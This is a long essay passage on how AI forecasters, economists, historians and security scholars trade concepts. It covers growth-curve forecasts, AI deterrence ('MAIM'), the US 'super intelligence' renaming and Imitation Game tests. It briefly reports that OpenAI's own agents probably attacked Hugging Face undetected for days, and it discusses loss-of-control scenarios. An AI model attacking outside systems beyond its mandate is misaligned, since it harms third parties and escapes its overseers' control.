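Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post. He had earlier written in *Hyperbolic growth* that his view of the future was "strongly influenced" by a list of how long world output had taken to double. The doubling times fall from 1,000 years to 600, 200, 100 and 40, and reach 15 in 1975 before lengthening again. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. But he objected that a model with separate revolutions has more adjustable parts than one smooth trend, so it should fit better and deserves less credit when it does. He also thought that Garfinkel's long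 list of differences between farming and industrial societies made a sudden break harder to explain, because the explanation would have to cover why so many things changed together. Garfinkel replied that they did change within a few centuries, even if nobody has a fully satisfying account of why.

By the end they disagreed less than it first seemed. Christiano said that history gives him a "maybe, maybe not" about another acceleration, and that this is already a large departure from the common assumption that the future will be like the recent past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, part of a series arguing that this may be the most important century in history, likewise says the old data fit acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. They still differ on the forecast. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that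 if Hanson's periods are the right description, growth should stay slower for now than the smooth curve implies, but could suddenly become much faster.

### What a base rate leaves out

A base rate is how often some kind of event has happened in the past, which a forecaster takes as a first estimate before considering the details of the case. Roodman (2026) returned to his model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* and presented it as a base-rate estimate. Present conditions suggest that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries are catching up. Roodman contrasted this with an "outside view" based on twelve thousand years of output, and again got a median year of 2047. Christiano argues more simply that output growth has often sped up, so each doubling of output brings a significant chance that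 it will do so again.

Calculating a base rate requires deciding which events are of the same kind and how many there were. Hanson's three periods have two transitions between them, and he reached three transitions by counting an earlier one, from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. Historians disagree even about cases that look simpler. Garfinkel and Christiano could not settle whether "intensive agriculture" began at an identifiable time or whether archaeologists apply the term to whatever farming was going on when a population started to rise. If archaeologists do use the term that way, it is circular to say that intensive agriculture caused the rise.

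The method also treats historical causes as random variation. In Kremer's table the Black Death is a comment beside a negative growth rate, and Roodman calls the downturns in his simulations "statistical Black Deaths". This is reasonable for estimating how much growth fluctuates, but it leaves out what a historian of the plague would want to explain, such as why some regions recovered and others did not, and whether the survivors lived differently afterwards. Some of that might matter to a forecast, since a pandemic that raises wages could encourage people to invent machines, as high wages do in Allen's account.

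Disagreements about historical estimates also disappear when the estimates are combined into a growth curve. Guinnane reports that scholars in the early twentieth century put the population of North America north of Mexico City before European contact at 1.2 to 18 million, and that later research narrowed the range only to between 1.2 and 6.1 million. These figures affect how people judge colonialism, so the argument over them is partly moral. A forecaster who needs one world total has to pick a number, and readers of the finished curve can't see that there was a choice. Roodman calculated that, starting from 2019, the chance of output never exploding was 1 in 10^69. He noted that this allows for randomness and for uncertainty in the model's settings, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

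DeLong, whose output series Hanson and Christiano both used, draws a quite different lesson from the past. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he wrote that the singularity has already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. He was thinking of changes in work and freedom, which output figures do not measure.

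### What historians gain

Exact claims can be visibly wrong. Von Foerster's curve failed within a decade, when population growth began to slow. This showed that any model had to include incomes and family size, as Kremer's did. Historians' comparisons rarely fail so clearly, because someone who writes that AI "resembles" the steam engine could defend the remark against almost any outcome.

The curves can also be used to test whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past, which historians have long debated. Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also far above what the model predicted from earlier data. Three such results in a row are unlikely to be chance, and Roodman acknowledged that they are evidence of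 a break in his own smooth curve, the best known of its kind. The test relies on weak data for the years before 1700, but historians can dispute it point by point, which is harder to do with a metaphor.

Guinnane thinks economists' willingness to use the atlas discourages anyone from doing the work that would improve on it. That work can be extensive. To estimate England's population back to 1541, two historians started from a reliable census in 1841 and worked backwards using estimates of births, deaths and migration. Assembling those series was the main work of the project, and few countries have the records to do the same.

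### Electrification and "AI as normal technology"

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes its central idea from history, whereas the growth curves take numbers. They argue that AI will change the economy about as slowly as electricity did. Their main example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who in 1990 compared the electric motor with the computer. For almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, then reorganised the work and trained people differently.

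Narayanan and Kapoor take from this a distinction between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them well. AI companies may invent methods very quickly. But getting people to use the products well depends on organisations, laws and habits, which change more slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic effects to take decades.

Forecasters' simplest reply is that AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity needed wires and new buildings. This addresses the need for infrastructure but not David's main point, which was that firms had to learn a new way of working. A better reply is that AI can speed up AI research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise, whereas electric motors did not design better electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a lot of what makes a system useful can only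 be learned in real use, and that people will have to learn it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That is plausible for surgery and less so for writing software, where a failed test does little harm.

A third reply accepts the history but changes the estimate. Scott Alexander, for example, starts from how fast the personal computer spread and expects AI to spread faster. Roodman's essay is compatible with both sides. He says new inventions take time to adopt, and these delays would keep output from ever becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous.

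Like Roodman's work, the electrification argument relies on a base rate, but of delays instead of accelerations, and it is open to the same questions about which cases belong together. David studied the American factory, and a different technology, such as the mobile phone, would suggest a shorter wait. But the argument keeps more of the history than the growth curves do, because it explains the delay by firms' need to change how they worked. Researchers can check whether that explanation applies to AI without waiting forty years. If firms are getting large gains from AI without having changed how they work, the comparison fails.

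### Dominated or absent?

There is little sign here that historians were under pressure to adopt the forecasters' vocabulary. Few wrote about timelines and gave probabilities, or complained of having to. A psychiatrist and his co-author compiled the population figures, a cyberneticist and later some economists fitted curves to them, and an AI funder paid for the best-known curve. Garfinkel, who did the most to bring historians' accounts to the forecasters, did so in his spare time. Guinnane addressed economists who run regressions on those figures, and he wrote in their terms, with simulations of measurement error. Those are his own professional terms too, since he works in an economics department. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who read an economic historian's old paper.

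So historians look more absent than dominated. Low standing does not explain their absence, since Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with growth theorists for work on what allows technology to keep producing growth. Nor does any institution keep historians out the way an elite does in an enforced trading zone, because anyone can read the forecasters' forums. Historians may think the question is badly posed. Many distrust predictions of any kind, and their discipline, which gives recognition for books about particular places, has little reason to reward a historian for helping to predict when a singularity will happen.

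Historians' work is used in this debate, but historians themselves do not take part. The atlas is close to a boundary object, since general readers could browse it while economists used it as a dataset. At the Berkeley museum, though, the founder was there to complain when trappers ruined the skulls, whereas nobody in this exchange has the job of objecting when Kremer or Roodman misjudges an ancient population figure. The 2026 abstract of Roodman's model gives the same median year as in 2020 and does not mention the dispute over the data. An abstract has little room for caveats, and the 2020 essay was open about how conjectural the early numbers are, but many readers will see only the median year.

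Forecasters could consult historians without asking them for a prediction. Christiano and Garfinkel agreed that the world's population in the year 1 matters and that nobody knows it well. A historian of Rome or Han China could not settle the number, but could say which parts of the total rest on censuses, which rest on guesses, and how far apart the defensible guesses are. The forecaster would then fit the growth curve to both ends of that range and report two dates, or find that one end gives no date.

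## Security scholars: deterrence, arms races and official "superintelligence"

AI writers have taken a whole theory from security scholars, whereas forecasters took figures from historians. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) models its plan for advanced AI on nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. None of them is a security scholar, but they draw on the work of several, including the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and the political scientists Graham Allison and James Fearon.

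Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a counterpart, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described relations between the AI superpowers.

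### The argument for sabotage

Their reasoning has five premises:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger every other state.
3. States put survival first, so rivals will act before either can happen.
4. Rivals can discover a dangerous AI project and disable it.
5. Governments know all this, so they will hold back from bids for dominance that they expect others to wreck.

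Rivals therefore have reason to fear a project whether it succeeds or fails. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because a government that trusts another's intentions may still doubt its engineers' competence.

Hendrycks and colleagues call sole control a "strategic monopoly". It would require weapons that break nuclear deterrence, such as sensors that locate hidden submarines or a missile defence that stops any retaliation. They think a state could achieve it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research on their own. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a year would bring a decade's progress. But if Cunningham and his colleagues are right that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is still too weak to sustain itself, a lead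 in AI may be small enough for rivals to close, and sabotage looks less urgent.

The case that sabotage is easy is more concrete. Attackers can climb an "escalation ladder", a term Kahn made famous, from spying to covert damage such as corrupting training data, then to open cyberattacks on cooling and power, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Burying a data centre for protection could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

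### Does deterrence theory support it?

Deterrence theorists usually say that a threat works only if the other side knows what it must not do, believes the threat, and expects to be left alone if it complies. The side making the threat must also be able to detect violations. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with AI than with nuclear weapons.

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American aircraft soon detected the radioactive debris. A dangerous training run leaves no such trace, and from orbit a data centre automating AI research looks much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying is easy, because a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most companies. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre without revealing its secrets, though they call this speculative.

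Spying is a good way to learn what a company plans, but a weaker way to learn what its systems are doing, because the company itself may not know. According to the "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report", which OpenAI published in August 2026, OpenAI did not establish until 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July.

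Nuclear powers can set red lines at distinct events, such as a launch or an invasion, but AI research is being automated gradually. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, and nobody has said whether a rival should act at 26%, 60% or 95%. The escalation ladder lists what an attacker might do but not which action by the victim would justify each step. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They divide the problems of AI strategy into "tame" ones, which have clear criteria for success, and "wicked" ones, which do not. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as tame, and defining thresholds and signalling intent as wicked.

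That concession is awkward for the claim that MAIM already exists, though they could reply that nuclear deterrence also came before its rules. Moscow and Washington had no hotline until 1963 and did not agree to limit missile defences until the 1972 treaty that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model.

The precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite make the threat of sabotage harder to believe. They mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Russell's proposal went nowhere, and China tested a bomb in 1964. When the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, the Soviet Union built its own bomb and did not sabotage the American programme. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear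 weapons to retaliate with, and it went on enriching uranium afterwards. This record suggests that great powers often consider attacking each other's projects and then hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that superintelligence raises the stakes, and that cyberattacks give governments an option well short of war.

One advantage Hendrycks and colleagues see in cyberattacks is that training runs are unpredictable, so an attack can pass for an ordinary fault. But an engineer who thinks a run failed because of a bug will fix the bug and restart the run. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge even when particular acts are secret. This might work if governments announced what they were prepared to do, as nuclear powers have done.

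Hendrycks and colleagues cite Fearon's theory of war in discussing preventive attack, but the theory also creates a problem for them. Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war harms both sides and some bargain should suit them better. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Hendrycks and colleagues use this fear of a stronger rival to explain why states would sabotage an AI project. Their argument needs that fear to produce a standoff, but Fearon uses it to explain why wars start.

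A state that strikes first under MAD is still destroyed, but under MAIM it may delay its rival's project while its own continues, at least until the rival strikes back. A state could therefore sabotage a competitor to get ahead, even if that competitor had stayed well within any agreed limit. Inspections would reduce this temptation by showing who was complying, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend them, but a government would have to open its data centres to the people most able to attack them.

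In 2025 Wang and his co-authors expected MAIM to produce a stalemate that might postpone superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November 2026 he published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", urging AI researchers to leave the "default path". Wang may still believe in deterrence, but the essay's title suggests that it has not delayed superintelligence by much.

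### What makes a race an arms race

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington described an arms race as a competitive build-up of weapons in peacetime by two states or coalitions, driven by conflicting aims or mutual fear. Later scholars have argued over the details, but most keep the idea that each side arms because the other does, so a state that would buy the same weapons without a rival is not in an arms race.

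AI writers use "race" more loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues write of a "bitter race to maximize AI capabilities" and say that some of the world's most powerful corporations are financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". The original Manhattan Project was a government programme that consumed 0.4% of American GDP. Companies that compete for customers would spend heavily on AI even if China had no AI industry, so much of the growth in spending is not an arms race in Huntington's sense. Military uses of AI may fit better, since armies watch one another. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

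Government behaviour only partly fits the "arms race" label. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, as a state in an arms race would be expected to, but it also licenses the sale of some, including Nvidia's H200. The two governments held their first round of AI talks under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, and officials set the next round for 27 November, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. If the governments had seen AI mainly as a weapon, they might have sent defence ministers or arms-control negotiators instead.

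Calling the competition an arms race can still make it more like one. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In fact, the United States was ahead. A security scholar who knows this case will look beyond the word "race" and ask who believes that a rival is ahead in AI, on what evidence, and who gains from the belief.

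### "Loss of control" and "decisive strategic advantage"

Security scholars have borrowed from AI writers in return. Hendrycks and colleagues cite *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, which did much of the early work on nuclear strategy. The paper takes its central term, "artificial general intelligence", from AI developers, who use it to name their goal.

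Security scholars used the term "loss of control" before writers on AI made it prominent. Cold War strategists worried that leaders could lose control of a crisis, for example because a local commander fired without permission. In the AI sense, people lose control of a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Companies and armies could come to depend on AI so much that nobody can switch it off, somebody could release a dangerous system on purpose, or automated research could advance faster than its safeguards.

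The AI sense of "superintelligence" adds a danger that neither side wants, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate. It can also draw attention away from the organisations around the machine. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance above 10% of losing control to avoid falling behind. Engineers could not fix that problem by improving the model, because it concerns how governments make decisions under pressure.

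In *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the Cuban Missile Crisis, Allison showed how much governments' behaviour depends on the routines of their organisations and on bargaining between officials. Hendrycks and colleagues cite his later work on the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power alarms an established one. That theory treats states as single actors, and they leave out his earlier argument about why this can mislead.

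Liao similarly warns that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He adds that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA. Security scholars are well placed to write those scenarios because they have spent decades studying false alarms and misread signals.

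"Decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. "Strategic monopoly" expresses nearly the same idea in words that sound like security studies. Older terms such as "nuclear superiority" described a comparison between two arsenals, and strategists argued for decades about whether superiority was useful. A decisive strategic advantage is useful by definition, since a lead that could not be used for domination would not be decisive.

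The early Cold War gives reason to doubt that a technical lead turns so easily into control. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but Hernán Cortés also had smallpox and many thousands of indigenous allies who hated Aztec rule. They can fairly reply that superintelligence would be more than one better weapon, because it would speed up all later military invention. But armies would still have to build the inventions, train with them and get political leaders to use them, and writers who call the lead decisive leave out these steps.

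### One dialogue, two names

Governments have more power over words than any of the groups in this debate, and in September 2026 the American government adopted "super intelligence", a favourite term of the forecasters. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Days later Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

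Chinese sources don't support this. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)", and The Express Tribune reported that a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Reuters, Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, a polite response that doesn't commit China to anything. Each government has since kept using its own terms.

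| Occasion in 2026 | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| After the September summit | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" |
| After the Shenzhen summit in November | Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | AI should remain "under human control" |

The September wording comes from Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), in which a foreign ministry spokesman also said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The November wording comes from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which gives both Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting.

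The talks have continued despite the difference in names. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the kind of thin agreement Galison describes.

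Thin agreement is riskier in military matters. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding on military decisions, so outsiders know of it only from Bessent's interview and Xinhua's summary. Washington's legal definition of "SI" covers far more than superintelligence. Read literally, Bessent's words would require a person to approve each shot from an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles, if the gun's software counts as AI, though he probably didn't mean that. Deterrence theorists want each government to know exactly what the other has promised, but neither side has published a text on this point.

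### What the White House took and what it left

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term means the same as the old one in federal law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises the definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set. Software that recommends films would qualify, though it is nowhere near superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues use the word.

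So the government adopted the word without its meaning, which leaves people who worry about superintelligence without a name for it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who shared Wang's essay, called on lawmakers to "ban artificial superintelligence". In the administration's vocabulary, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover spam filters. The change would also hinder deterrence, because if Washington warned a rival against building superintelligence, it would have to explain that it did not mean the software already on US government websites.

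The order's purpose seems to be domestic. The White House wants a name that reflects what the systems can do, and Trump is also trying to improve the technology's poor reputation with voters, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A foreign government that read "super intelligence" as a statement of military ambition would be misreading a term meant to appeal to American voters.

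The same day, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Apart from its title, the accord uses the language of the AI companies in the passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which refer to "frontier models" and to monitoring their "capabilities and alignment". Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, similar to how large firms check their accounts. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

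The accord only partly reverses the pattern that Galison suspected in the case of radar. The stronger party supplied a word, as he would expect, but the engineers and their companies supplied most of the others, along with the procedures. The quoted passages contain nothing from deterrence theory, and no thresholds, threats or mention of a rival state. Trump has since created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. This puts an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, so security officials may get more say than security scholars have had.

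### Can a government enforce a word?

Within the executive branch, the order comes closer to an enforced trading zone than anything a donor or forecaster has done. It has institutional authority, and under it the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, so agency staff have no realistic way to refuse. Yet the elite in an enforced zone keeps its expertise to itself, and the White House has little AI expertise to withhold. Trump can tell a government scientist which word to use for a model, but the scientist still depends on the company to learn how the model works.

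Outside the government, the pressure to use the new term is weaker and less certain, because the order places no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. Arnold & Porter still advise companies to consider their wording carefully in bids and filings, since an agency that ignores the old term might ignore a document that uses it. VOA, which the American government funds, already writes "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)", which shows that it does not expect readers to know the new name. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event.

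Trump has tried to go further. On 8 October he posted that the White House regards people who say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. The commission did not immediately give details. A binding rule would probably require a formal process and a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

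Security scholars are under less pressure than any of these groups. AI writers chose to borrow their theory, and nobody ordered RAND's analysts to adopt the term "artificial general intelligence". Security journals can keep using "AI", and a strategist who thinks MAIM gets deterrence wrong can say so in the terms of deterrence theory. The bigger problem for these scholars is that officials have set up talks and an accord that use little of what they know about signalling and crises.

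The word will matter most if it changes the law. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and say whether it should replace the definition of artificial intelligence in existing statutes. A narrower definition would exempt some products from laws that now cover them, and a broader one would extend those laws to others. Only Congress can change the statutes, and Democrats, who won both houses in November, will control it from January.

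## Testing whether the groups understand each other

Counting how often a group uses a word doesn't show whether the group understands it. A president can order officials to write "super intelligence" without making them understand what forecasters mean by it. Economists and historians may also use borrowed words without understanding them.

The difference matters for deciding whether a trading zone is fractionated. Most economists in a fractionated zone never need to talk like forecasters. But unless a boundary object is enough to coordinate the two groups, a few people must have interactional expertise, and each group needs some of these people if the groups are to correct each other.

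Anyone with a glossary can imitate jargon, so a test of fluency needs questions that can't be answered from a glossary. Suppose a new model completes tasks twice as long as its predecessor did but scores hardly any better on an index of benchmarks. A forecaster asked whether this shortens her timeline will want to know which tasks got longer and whether the developers trained the model on similar ones. An imitator will probably reply that timelines are uncertain and that everyone should update. An economist can test a forecaster in a similar way by describing a firm that gave all its staff an AI assistant and saw no rise in productivity after a year. Another economist would ask how comparable firms did and whether this one reorganised its work. A forecaster who has read a little economics might just say that diffusion takes time.

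### The Imitation Game

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, turn this kind of questioning into an experiment adapted from the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. The judge and one hidden player belong to the same group, and a second hidden player from another group pretends to belong to it. The judge types questions, usually six to eight in about an hour, and compares the two players' answers. The judge then guesses who is pretending, or says "don't know", and gives a reason and a level of confidence. Because the judge writes the questions and assesses the answers, the researchers can run the game without understanding the group they are studying.

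The score is the pass rate:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

The pass rate is 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses)/all guesses, where "all guesses" includes the "don't knows". It is 0% if judges always spot the pretender and 100% if they are wrong as often as they are right. In one set of games in Granada, Spain, men posed as women, and the female judges guessed right 86 times, guessed wrong 12 times and answered "don't know" 27 times. The pass rate was 1 − (86 − 12)/125, or 41%.

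In large games, a few dozen people first play live, which produces questions and genuine answers. About 200 pretenders then answer the same questions online. Software pairs each pretender's answers with a genuine set, and about 50 new judges read eight pairs each. With 200 pairs, a difference of 10 to 15 points between two pass rates is usually statistically significant.

The result most relevant to AI comes from a much smaller study, in which blind people posing as sighted had a pass rate of 86%, compared with 13% for sighted people posing as blind. Collins and colleagues explain that blind people hear the sighted talk all their lives, but sighted people rarely hear how the blind talk among themselves. Blind people have little choice about this, since almost everyone around them can see. If one group's vocabulary dominates debates on AI, a similar gap could develop, with other groups understanding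 the dominant group better than it understands them.

When Collins posed as a gravitational-wave physicist, nine physicists compared his answers with a real one's. Seven could not tell which were his, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

Other results show why a pass rate shouldn't be read on its own. In Granada, the pass rate fell from 68% to 36% with female judges and from 84% to 57% with male judges when groups of four wrote the questions instead of individuals, probably because the groups pooled what they knew and dropped eccentric questions. The pretenders came from the same pool of students, so the drop reflects harder questions rather than less understanding. In another study, straight men posed as gay men in Cardiff and in Wrocław, Poland. The researchers expected a higher pass rate in Cardiff, but the two rates, 65% and 58%, were not significantly different. The questions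 did differ significantly: 59% of those in Wrocław asked about a man's own life, against 32% in Cardiff, where players asked about tastes and knowledge twice as often as in Wrocław.

### Does a fluent outsider have to pass?

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object that the Imitation Game rewards outsiders for sounding like insiders, when outsiders are useful because they think differently. They prefer Collins and Evans's looser 2002 definition, under which an interactional expert knows enough to "interact interestingly" with specialists. Their main example is the American AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research. Researchers assumed they had to show a drug was safe before doctors could prescribe it. The activists replied that for patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment, the side effects of an untested drug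 could be less harmful than doing nothing, and they got the testing process changed. Plaisance and Kennedy think the activists would probably have failed an Imitation Game, because they were critical of the medical establishment and may have talked differently from people with a scientific education. Collins, by contrast, had a doctorate and a university post, like the physicists.

A historian who thinks "timelines" is a bad concept might likewise understand forecasters perfectly and still reveal in her first answer that she isn't one.

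In reply, Collins and Evans deny that they made passing the game a requirement. Most of their results are group averages, which don't show what any one person understands. For individuals, they suggest a thought experiment. Someone who claims to understand a field should ask whether they could pass if judges considered only the technical substance of their answers. If not, they should work out which questions they would fail and whether those gaps undermine what they want to say about the field. An economist planning to criticise a compute forecast could do this in an afternoon. On this account, the game is more useful for comparing groups than for certifying experts.

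Rodrigo Ribeiro, who studied the steel interpreters, and his co-author Lima raise a different objection, that the game measures the judges more than the pretenders. Colour-blind judges, for example, know that other people wrongly suppose colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can ask a question that catches pretenders out. People with ordinary colour vision ask weaker questions because they have seldom had to think about what is distinctive in their own experience. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that the judge affects the score and that judges from dominant groups may struggle to find revealing questions. They add that pretenders still have to give plausible answers, which is true but does not show how hard the questions were.

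### Economists as forecasters, forecasters as economists

A version for the AI debate would need two games. In one, forecasters write the questions and judge the answers while economists pose as forecasters, and in the other they swap roles. The organisers would have to leave out people who belong to both groups, such as economists at METR. Groups should write the questions, as in Granada. The pretenders should answer in a supervised room, because a player at home could ask a chatbot.

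Mathematics is harder to deal with because much of the grammar of economics is mathematical. Collins's judges could not ask mathematical questions, but the same ban here would make it too easy to pose as an economist. As a compromise, judges could ask what a low elasticity of substitution implies for wages, but not ask for a proof.

Suppose the two games gave these invented results.

| | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Pass rate |
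|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists pose as forecasters | 80 | 60 | 60 | 90% |
| Forecasters pose as economists | 150 | 20 | 30 | 35% |

The 55-point gap is far larger than chance would produce. The obvious reading is that economists have learned the forecasters' language but not vice versa, so the trade is unequal.

But the forecasters may have asked easy questions. The organisers could check by giving both sets of questions to 200 chemists who have had little to do with either group. If the chemists score 30% on the forecasters' questions and 25% on the economists', the economists really have learned a lot of the forecasters' language. If the chemists score 85% and 30%, each group knows only slightly more of the other's language than a chemist does, and the gap between the two groups' scores comes from the questions. The second outcome is quite possible, because forecasters write mostly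 in ordinary English about a young subject, whereas economists spend years learning their language.

Equal scores could mislead too. If economists who work on AI had adopted the forecasters' way of thinking, their questions would be about takeoff and timelines, and forecasters could answer them easily. Both pass rates would then be high, just as if each side had learned the other's language, even though only the economists had changed. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to read the questions, as the researchers did in Cardiff and Wrocław.

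Even a real gap shows who learned and not why, since economists might have studied forecasting out of curiosity.

A small trial would show little about whether the groups understand each other, because the pass rate would be too uncertain. In *Who are you?* (2026), a related game in which impostors mimic a particular person, judges picked the right player in 17 of 30 rounds, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. Under Collins's formula, the pass rate could then be anything from 54% to more than 100%. The questions people ask in small games can still be informative. Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2020) used 20 active Christians and 19 non-religious people in Finland to study how people tell members of their group from outsiders.

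A full-sized test in both directions would need about 550 people. Paying them $100 each would cost $55,000, before software and staff. The Cardiff team had a European grant of about €2.26 million for five years, but that paid for many games in several countries. Recruiting 200 forecasters willing to pose as economists might be harder than raising the money.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

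Nobody seems to have played this game with economists and forecasters. The nearest thing is a project on AI risk that Open Philanthropy funded in 2023, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, sceptics and people worried about AI read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The institute asked them to look for "cruxes", questions, most of them due to be answered by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

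| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

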